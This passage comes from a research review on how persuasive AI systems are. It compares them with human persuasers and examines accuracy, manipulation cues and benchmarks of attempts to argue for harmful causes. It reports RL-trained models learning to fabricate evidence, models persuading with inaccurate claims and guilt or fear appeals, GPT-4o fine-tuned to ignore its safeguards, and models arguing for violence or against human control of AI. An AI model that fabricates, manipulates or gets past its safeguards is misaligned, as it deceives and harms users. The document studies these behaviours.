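The slope is also hard to read as a causal effect, because the researchers randomised the prompts, and a prompt changes more than the number of claims. In the third study, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic one. At 0.30 pp each, these should have added 5.2 pp, but the gain was only 2.8 pp. By contrast, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which should be worth about 0.35 pp, but it made them 2.32 pp more persuasive. Most of that gain must have come from something else, such as better arguments or a better choice of facts.

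The norms prompt is another exception, since in the third study it led to almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was less persuasive. Overall, the team estimates that claim density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and 75% among developers' models. The prompts that left people feeling they had learned a lot were also the most persuasive, which supports a role for information, but people may also say they learned a lot because they were persuaded. Researchers who later compared AI systems with skilled humans ran a more direct test by slowing the AI to human speed.

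### Persuasion and accuracy

Many of the claims were inaccurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across all studies, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The share was lower under the information prompt. The table below gives results from the third study, with the average for the other seven prompts first in each cell and the figure for the information prompt second.

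| Model | Persuasive effect (pp) | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two under the other prompts. Its instructions were to provide high-quality facts, and nobody had told it to mislead. It may have run out of facts it could state accurately.

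Training showed a similar link between greater persuasion and lower accuracy. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models, while imitation raised it by 4.9 points without making them significantly more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. But among open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the third study, the reward model made developers' models 0.80 points more persuasive with no clear change in accuracy.

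Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were mainly a byproduct, rather than the reason people were persuaded. When they told Llama3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it was 0.73 pp less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but the difference was not significant. This is a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. A comparison across experimental conditions in the third study is more informative. Each additional claim was associated with 0.31 pp more persuasion, but with almost none if the claim was inaccurate. The conditions also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that false claims are useless, but it gives no sign that they worked better than true ones.

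### Reinforcement learning against a simulated listener

Reinforcement learning is a more powerful way to train for persuasion than selection with a reward model, which can only pick the best of what a model already writes. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training changes its parameters so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This requires a large number of conversations, so researchers often replace the human listener with another language model.

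Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to persuade using records of historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. The model being trained, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability. For a juror who started at 0.1, the largest possible rise was 0.9. After 100 training steps, the average rise for such a juror increased from 0.49 to 0.86 with the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 with the 8B model.

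The prosecutors also learned to invent evidence. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six, and they became more common in two settings outside the training data, a house sale and nutrition advice. Fabrication and pressure were associated with larger shifts in belief, as were honest tactics such as logical appeals, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Some of the fabrication may have been error, since later versions of the models were worse at recognising their own false claims. Wei and colleagues found that combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean examples and a penalty for misaligned tactics balanced persuasion and honesty better than any one of these alone.

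These gains may not carry over to people. The trained models used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which might move a language model that has to report a number but would probably annoy a human juror. The same Qwen model both served as the juror and counted the fabrications, so the two roles could share blind spots. The link between fabrication and success also conflicts with the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, whose listeners were human.

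A reward based only on a conversation's final outcome gives little information about which messages worked. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) read the simulated listener's internal scores after each turn and use them to reward the persuader along the way. This could make reinforcement learning more effective, but if the simulated listener differs from real people, it could also fit the persuader more closely to that listener's quirks.

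### Why model size alone is a poor basis for forecasts

The next table compares the gains reported in *Levers* with the 1.59 pp gain that the pooled trend predicts from ten times more compute. The last column gives the increase in compute that would produce each gain on that trend.

| Change | Gain (pp) | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | 160 times |
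| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 29 times |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Ten times more compute | 1.59 | 10 times |
| Reward model, developers' models | 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 1.9 times |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) | 1.5 times |

The compute equivalents are rough. Given the uncertainty in the trend alone, the information prompt could have the same effect as anywhere from 12 to about 140 times more compute. But the prompt costs almost nothing, and anyone who can write instructions for a model can use it.

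The gains also do not add up, because the same prompt can have a larger effect on one model than on another. The information prompt added 1.9 pp to the older GPT-4o and 5.0 pp to GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation would have an effect of 15.9 pp, or 26.1 pp among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. GPT-4.5 with the information prompt had an effect of 15.5 pp, close to the combined estimate, although the reward model had chosen the replies in about half of those conversations.

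A forecast based only on model size therefore leaves out changes in prompts and post-training, both of which can happen faster than growth in size. But each of these improvements is a one-time gain, so a developer who already uses the best prompt cannot gain the same 2.29 percentage points again next year. The trend in compute gives a rough yearly rate, but these experiments don't show how often a new training method or prompt will produce another jump.

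## AI systems against skilled human persuaders

The gains from compute, training and prompting are measured against other AI systems. But campaigns, charities and fraudsters can also hire people, so the practical importance of AI persuasion depends on how persuasive AI is compared with a capable human.

Early comparisons produced conflicting results. Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* (2024) found no statistically significant difference between written arguments by Claude 3 Opus and those by human writers. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had demographic details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs that did not tie. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied widely between studies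 and that differences in context explained much of the variation.

In comparisons between AI systems and human persuaders, the humans were often crowd workers with little reason to try hard, so a model may have beaten them only because they made little effort.

### Paying people to persuade

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with human persuaders who were paid when they succeeded. In the first study, 888 of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker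 chose the answer they were promoting.

Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a human was. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when the promoted answer was correct (88.6% against 85.1%) and 10.3 points when it was wrong (45.7% against 35.4%).

These figures don't necessarily show that Claude had a special talent for deception, because it also had more room to improve on humans when promoting wrong answers. Human persuaders failed 64.6% of the time in that case, and Claude eliminated about 16% of those failures. When promoting correct answers, humans failed only 14.9% of the time, and Claude eliminated about 23% of those failures. By that measure, its advantage was no greater when it was misleading people.

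Claude's persuasiveness also declined over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues found that the models expressed more conviction than humans, which may have helped at first. But half of the promoted answers were wrong, so people may then have lost more trust in the models because they had sounded more certain.

### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

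Paying people to persuade makes them try harder but does not make them more skilled, so Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people who had shown that they could persuade. Their four preregistered experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions, such as raising the state pension age, before and after talking with a human or an AI system. The researchers did not tell them which it was. All the AI systems used the information prompt that worked best in *Levers*.

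The table shows the results for the four kinds of human persuader. Effects are relative to a neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
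| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted for the ten policy positions they expected to argue best, and those were the ones used. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

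The best persuader in each of these three groups won £1,000, with smaller prizes for the next three. Tournament winners and debaters could also earn up to about £15 per conversation, depending on how their persuasiveness compared with the AI's. For example, a debater half as persuasive as the AI would earn £7.50. The laypeople were offered less, a £10 bonus for the top tenth, following the arrangement used by Liu and colleagues.

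Skill clearly mattered, since the debaters' effect was nearly twice that of random laypeople. But the AI's average effect was about 12.9 percentage points, and it beat the debaters on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position, although those who already agreed had less room to move.

A group average could still hide a few people who matched the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for them by estimating a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, 4.0 pp below the AI's. Because each estimate rests on only about 13 conversations, the researchers used a method that pulls extreme results towards the average, which makes outliers harder to see. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above the AI's at the 5% significance level. If every person were exactly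 as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would produce about 16. A person who matches the AI may exist, but such people must be rare even among champions.

### Coaching, and two figures for the debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues next tried to teach the debaters the AI's methods. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and reread their own conversations to see how far each one had changed the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

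The debaters wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), a gain that could easily be due to chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 percentage points (2.5 to 5.7).

The paper gives the gap before coaching as 6.0 pp, while the table gives 4.6 pp, because the figures come from different statistical fits. The table's fit pools the first three experiments and compares every human group with the same overall AI average, so 4.6 pp is better for ranking debaters against canvassers or laypeople. The second fit uses only the first two experiments and compares debaters with the AI's result in an individual experiment. It produced both the 6.0 pp and 4.1 pp figures, so those are the two to compare when judging the coaching.

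On the second fit, the gap narrowed by 1.9 percentage points, but the debaters' improvement accounts for only about half of that. The rest presumably reflects a slightly lower estimate for the AI in the second experiment. There is therefore strong evidence that coached debaters remained behind, but only weak evidence that coaching helped. Eight hours is also a short time to change habits that debaters built over an average of nearly nine years.

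### Human length at human speed

In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI began replying in less than a second and wrote 294 words. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a constrained AI to the second experiment. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply, and its messages averaged about 51 words.

The models did not reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day to bring the overall average into line:

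$$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t M_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the new limit, $E$ is the debaters' average message length, $p_t$ is the share of the planned conversations already completed, and $M_t$ is the model's average message length so far. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its limit for the remaining conversations becomes (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words.

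The constraint cut the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 pp to 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6). The platform assigned people at random to the fast or slow version, so this is good evidence that the AI's speed and length caused its advantage. Both versions averaged about six and a half turns, so the result is not explained by people leaving the slow conversations sooner.

The unconstrained AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, compared with 330 for the constrained AI and 290 for the coached debaters. These estimates multiply average message length by the average number of turns. The constraint reduced the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 7 points,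 but it seemed more human than the unconstrained version.

These results fit the earlier finding that models persuade better when they make more claims. In the first two experiments, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of persuaders. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between humans and AI was no longer statistically significant.

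Still, the constraint changed several things at once. A longer message can answer more objections and explain each point more fully, and people may lose interest while they wait 92 seconds for a reply. The experiment shows that volume and speed together produce the AI's lead, but it does not show that the claims themselves cause it.

The coached debaters were as persuasive as the constrained AI despite making fewer claims, which is a reason to doubt that the number of claims explains everything. Their claims increased by 54%, or about 1.6, which implies between four and five per conversation after coaching. The constrained AI made about 12. When the AI's claims fell threefold, from 37 to 12, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 pp. On the same proportional scale, the debaters should have been more than 3 pp behind the constrained AI. Perhaps they chose their facts better, or had some other advantage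 that made up for having fewer.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the chat software's rules may also have slowed the human persuaders down. The software disabled copying and pasting for everyone, to keep AI-generated text out of the human side, and it prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker without these limits, using a file of prepared answers, could send far more information than the debaters did. That is a reason to expect a smaller gap between AI and human persuaders in some workplaces, though an AI system outside an experiment would not need to slow down either.

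Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were much less accurate, so more information does not necessarily leave people better informed.

### Donations to Save the Children

People who report a different opinion may not act on it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action. Their fourth experiment therefore measured whether people gave away money.

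Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI system about a neutral topic. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to use concrete facts to explain what a donation would achieve.

In the latest version of the paper, Claude increased donations by 21.3 percentage points (pp) of the bonus relative to the control group, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pp. Claude therefore raised nearly 15 pence more per participant than the canvassers. The first version, from June 2026, reported effects of 17.2 and 6.4 pp.

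The claim that Claude was more than three times as effective comes from dividing 21.3 by 6.6. That ratio is less certain than the difference because the canvassers' effect is small and imprecise. In the first version, the interval for their effect was 0.0 to 12.8 pp, which is consistent with a ratio much lower or higher than three. Claude's lead over the canvassers is clear, with an interval of 6.4 to 15.1 pp.

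According to the first version's figures, Claude raised the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points compared with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors by 12.9 pence. Most of Claude's donors would therefore probably have given to a canvasser too, but less.

Afterwards, participants rated their partner on seven techniques that might increase donations. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, including six that its prompt did not mention. One of the largest differences, 12.6 points, was for commitment escalation, in which a persuader secures a small agreement and then asks for a larger one. Claude may have used pressure tactics without being told to, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated everything about it more generously. Claude's higher scores on all 14 questions behind these ratings are consistent with the second explanation. Reading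 the conversations for the tactics would be a better test than asking the recipients.

### Whether newer models did better

The experiments used six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper describes Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Import AI 462* (2026) that Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were the strongest persuaders, followed by the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

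This ranking only partly supports the idea that newer models persuade better. Opus 4.6 ranked above the older Opus 4.1, but Opus 4.1 also ranked above GPT-5.4, which is newer. The company that made a model seems to have mattered at least as much as the model's age. Several models came out after the first experiment began, so they can't all have been tested on the same participants throughout.

The AI average did not obviously rise over time either. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the results of the first three experiments, although the later ones could include newer models. But seven months is a short period, and a gain of about 1 percentage point a year, which the trend in compute might predict, would be too small to notice.

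These results also cannot be combined with those from *Levers* to extend the trend, because the control groups and the issues were different. In Anthropic's earlier test, persuasiveness rose with each generation of its models, but that test used written arguments instead of conversations.

### What remained after five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to answer the questions again. The median delay was 10 months for the first two experiments, 5 months for the third and 4.5 months for the donation experiment. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. If they faded in the same proportion, the AI's lead over the human groups would now be about 1 percentage point.

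In *Levers*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. An effect that lost 60% of its size every month would be down to 1% after five months. The larger remainder here suggests that most of the loss happens early and that a small part of the effect lasts much longer. This is a rough comparison between different studies, and the researchers did not preregister the follow-up. People who answer a survey ten months later may also differ from those who don't.

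Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus at the follow-up and could again give some of it away. The earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

How much this matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that changes people's opinions a year before an election would lose most of the effect by polling day. A fundraiser or fraudster needs only one decision and keeps the money even after the person's enthusiasm fades. A persuader could also talk to the same people again. Repeated conversations might maintain or strengthen the effect, or people might become harder to persuade, as they did with Claude in the quiz experiment.

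### Strangers typing for fourteen minutes

The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid to take part. A system that is very persuasive over that time may have almost no effect on someone who closes the window after the first message.

Every human persuader was a stranger to the person they were trying to persuade. A doctor, friend or colleague has a reputation that a stranger cannot establish in a few short messages, so the AI's lead may not hold against people the audience already trusts.

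The text format may also have favored the AI. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they can read expressions and talk much faster than they can type. The constraint experiment suggests that speaking could help them by letting them convey more in the same time. Hackenburg and colleagues point to other studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive listening over video added nothing. Those studies did not compare a human speaker with an AI system, so they don't show how large the gap between the two would be in a spoken conversation.

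Participants also had little at stake, since they could lose at most £1 by giving money away and nothing by changing their minds about pensions. Nobody argued the opposing case during these conversations, whereas voters in a real campaign hear from both sides, and each side may have its own AI system.

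## How often models manipulate, and whether it works

Participants' ratings of Claude's tactics in the donation experiment measured manipulation only indirectly. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted the manipulative tactics in Gemini 3 Pro's replies and measured whether people changed their minds. Gemini used them much more often when instructed to, but this did not reliably make it more persuasive.

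### Eight cues and two prompts

The study consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two made-up food supplements. About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to promote one side. One version of the instructions also required specific manipulative cues, while the other required none and prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant.

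A second language model then checked every reply in the policy experiments for eight cues, which the researchers chose from the taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues after consulting outside experts. The cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, blaming or disparaging an out-group, making people doubt the information around them (such as the news), and making people doubt their own perception or memory.

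When the prompt asked for manipulation, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of the eight cues, compared with 8.8% when the model had only the covert goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group were the most common. The share of conversations containing a cue could be much higher than the share of replies. Each conversation had five replies, so a rate of 8.8% could mean a cue in up to 44% of conversations.

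Both rates apply only to public policy, because the researchers had tested their AI judge only on policy conversations. The study gives no rate for investments or supplements.

### How reliable the count is

Counting cues takes judgement. An appeal to fear, for example, counts only if it exaggerates a danger or invents one. A reply arguing against police use of live facial recognition, one of the policies, might accurately mention wrongful arrests, or it might claim that anyone who attends a protest will end up on a watch list. The judge has to know how serious the danger is to tell these apart.

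On a set of clear examples labelled by university professors, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. It caught 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of its positive verdicts were correct. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged nearly 5% of the clean examples, which matters when real cues are rare. If the judge catches a share $r$ of the replies with a cue and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those without one, a measured rate $m$ corresponds to a true rate of

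$$t = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

With $r$ = 0.938 and $f$ = 0.046, the measured rate of 8.8% implies a true rate of 4.7%. With no false alarms ($f$ = 0), it implies 9.4%. The measured rate of 30.3% changes much less, to between 29% and 32%. Gemini may therefore have used cues three to six times as often when the prompt asked for them.

The judge did much worse on a harder set, made up mostly of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It matched human raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts also labelled a few of these cases, and their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with lay raters was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues read this as a sign that the judge applies a more consistent standard for manipulation than laypeople do. That may be true, but 0.15 is close to chance, so perhaps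 the borderline cases have no answer that people would agree on. The count is much better evidence about blatant manipulation than subtle manipulation.

### The rate in ordinary use

Both prompts gave Gemini a hidden goal, so neither 8.8% nor 30.3% is the rate at which it manipulates ordinary users. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a policy usually gets a model that hasn't been told to persuade them. The 8.8% figure fits cases where a company or campaign sets up a chatbot to promote a product or policy but doesn't tell it to use manipulative tactics.

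The closest figure to a rate for ordinary use comes from a set of conversations with simulated people, in which Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to help the person reach a decision without favouring a side. 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative cue. This may be too high, because prompts with a hidden goal produced rates of 22.3% and 64.5% in simulated conversations, more than twice those with real people. Some or all of the 1.9% could also be false alarms, since the judge wrongly flagged a larger share of the clean examples in the validation set. The figure is therefore weak evidence that Gemini manipulates people without being given a reason to, but fairly good evidence that the hidden goal accounts for most of the 22.3%.

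Developers could look for manipulation in records of real conversations. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) lists this among five ways to study influence. The others are tests of whether a model refuses, automated conversations with simulated users, attempts by experts to defeat a model's safeguards, and randomised experiments with people. Conversation records would show how often manipulation occurs in practice, but they have no control group, so they would not show what users would have believed otherwise.

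### More cues without reliably more persuasion

The table shows what percentage of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side that Gemini or the cards promoted. The percentages come from the participant counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Topic | Information cards | Gemini, covert goal only | Gemini, told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
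| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the rate of manipulative cues more than tripled when Gemini was told to manipulate, but only about 3 percentage points more people switched sides (95% interval roughly −3 to 10). The two prompts also had similar effects on the other three outcomes: whether people strengthened a view they already held, signed a petition, or gave up part of their bonus for a campaign group. With either prompt, Gemini got more people to switch than the cards did, so it was persuasive without the extra manipulation.

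Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict success. This is a fair summary, but the cues may still have an effect. An effect of several points would fit the policy data. Many people in the covert-goal group also saw at least one cue, so the two groups' exposure differed less than the tripled rate suggests. Across the three topics and four outcomes, the prompt that asked for manipulation did at least slightly better in all twelve comparisons, three of them significantly, though the comparisons aren't independent because the same people contributed to several outcomes.

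The largest gap was in health, where the share of people who switched was 14 points higher when the prompt asked for manipulation. With only the covert goal, Gemini did no better than the cards. Participants in the health conversations also rated Gemini more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5 instead of 2.8) and more helpful when its prompt asked for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics made the conversations less engaging. The longer instructions may have partly overcome this, in which case the 14-point gap would be due more to livelier conversation than to guilt or fear. The two explanations are hard to separate without a count of cues in the health conversations.

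An instruction to manipulate might also make a model less persuasive in one respect, because appeals to guilt leave less room for facts. Hackenburg and colleagues got their best results by asking for facts and evidence. If manipulative cues displace some of those facts, the loss could roughly cancel the gain from the cues.

Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between countries. Results from India differed significantly from UK or US results in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons pool people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards, so they don't show that AI manipulation works better in one country than another. The differences could reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or risk a bonus.

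### Which cues went with a change of mind

The researchers also checked whether people changed more in conversations that contained a particular cue. They later corrected a data-filtering error in this analysis. In the corrected results, people were less likely to move towards Gemini's position, or to act on it, after appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when Gemini disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information.

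These results don't establish that guilt backfires or that blame works, because Gemini chose when to use each cue. It may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. If, for example, it tried facts first and warned of disaster only when the person still disagreed after three replies, appeals to fear would be most common in the conversations that were going badly, even if they helped a little each time. The subject also matters, since some policies offer an obvious group to blame and are also ones on which people change their minds easily.

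Some of the correlations could also be due to chance. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, although the researchers left out the rarest cues. Even if none of the 32 were real, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold, and the researchers did not correct for this. A better test would randomly assign the cues, for example by having the same model argue the same case with and without an appeal to guilt.

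### Counting attempts without measuring success

Experimenters can't ethically try to talk volunteers into terrorism to see whether it works, but they can test whether a model would try. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built a benchmark for this, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds.

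The benchmark has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. The categories are harmless facts, harmless opinions ("cake is better than pie"), controversial issues, conspiracy theories, the removal of human control over AI, and acts that almost everyone considers harmful, which include physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, torture and the sexual assault of minors. A prompt tells the model under test to persuade a user of the statement "as if your life depends on it". GPT-4o plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100. After each of the model's replies, another copy of GPT-4o classifies whether it was an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model checks whether it was a refusal. The headline figures use only the first reply.

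Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) argue in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that measuring only whether persuasion succeeds misses part of the danger. A message that fails to persuade one person may still leave them with doubts, or may persuade someone more vulnerable, and for the most serious crimes even a very low success rate could do great harm. Counting attempts also avoids relying on a simulated user to change its mind as a person would.

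All the models in the original test argued for every harmless position. GPT-4o also tried to persuade on 59 of the 100 clearly harmful statements. When the researchers asked it for direct help with the same 100 acts, it refused every time. Its safeguards evidently covered helping with a crime much better than encouraging someone else to commit one. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30% of the harmful cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused nearly all of them.

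The judge is more reliable here than in the count of cues, probably because the question is easier. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three researchers 84% of the time, on a sample chosen to include unusual cases. Kowal and colleagues also had five models judge the same conversations. Their estimates of GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65%, or from 57% to 74% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated user. The figure depends on the judge, but all five found that GPT-4o would usually try.

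### The results for newer models

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the clearly harmful statements. They also refused 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or against human control of AI. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all requests, including those about mass murder and child sexual abuse.

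Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended heavily on the settings. It was about 90% when the model did little reasoning and about 25% when it did a lot, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every reasoning level. Gemini's rate was 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one describing the conversation as a research study and the other asking the model to argue as if its life depended on it. A single figure for Gemini on this test therefore means little without the settings.

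These results date from February 2026, the same month Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduced a successor to Gemini 3 Pro, so they don't show how Google's current models would behave.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may attempt persuasion more often. In a five-week student project, *Reproducing FAR.AI's Study on LLMs*, Begmuratov (2026) tested four of them on the benchmark's 100 conspiracy statements, and they tried to persuade in 85–100% of cases. He also found that the safety training of small models worked less well in Uzbek, so a rate measured in English may be too low for other languages.

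A low attempt rate can also be easy to raise. Kowal and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on examples that taught it to ignore its safeguards. Its attempt rates on the five kinds of harmful topic rose from 48–91% to 93–100%. An attempt rate therefore measures how a model behaves as its developer released it, and is much less useful for predicting what a determined user could make it do.

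### What Google reports about its models

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy for severe risks, describes the manipulation risk in terms of "high manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse for large-scale harm. Google DeepMind (2026) also announced an exploratory capability threshold for harmful manipulation. A model could cross such a threshold if it manipulates very well but rarely, or stay below it if it manipulates often but badly.

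Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro had a higher propensity to manipulate than earlier Gemini models, but no evidence that this made it more effective. Kowal and colleagues object that the measured odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, with error bars too wide to establish whether the increase was real. They consider greater effectiveness the most likely explanation. A doubling is the best single estimate from those data, but a very uncertain one. Google's lack of evidence is not very reassuring either, because the experiment could have missed a large increase.

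The baseline matters when comparing this result with the later study by Akbulut and colleagues. A rise relative to Gemini 2.5 means that the newer model manipulates more than the older one under the same instructions. The 8.8% is how often it manipulates when it has a covert goal. Neither figure measures the rate when nobody has asked the model to persuade, and the simulated 1.9% is the only estimate of that rate.

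Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, noting that Flash is less capable. This is reasonable for persuasive skill, because a weaker model is unlikely to persuade much better than a stronger one. But a less capable model can still try to manipulate more often. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash made fewer harmful persuasion attempts than Gemini 3 Pro, but that the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers therefore have to measure the rate of attempts separately for each model.

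### What an attempt rate says about success

Researchers report Gemini 3 Pro's propensity as 8.8% in one test and about 90% in the other. The figures do not conflict, because the tests measure different behaviors. FAR.AI's benchmark measures whether a model complies with requests to argue for something harmful, and it would count a calm, factual argument as an attempt. Akbulut and colleagues measured which methods the model used to argue for ordinary positions. A model could show one behavior without the other, for example by refusing every request to promote violence but using guilt to sell a food supplement.

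Both measures also depend on an instruction. Kowal and colleagues tell the model whom to persuade and of what, so a high rate is evidence that people could misuse the model. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would manipulate for its own purposes. They acknowledge that such manipulation could be covert or develop over a long relationship with a user. A model that refuses an open request to persuade someone might still manipulate covertly.

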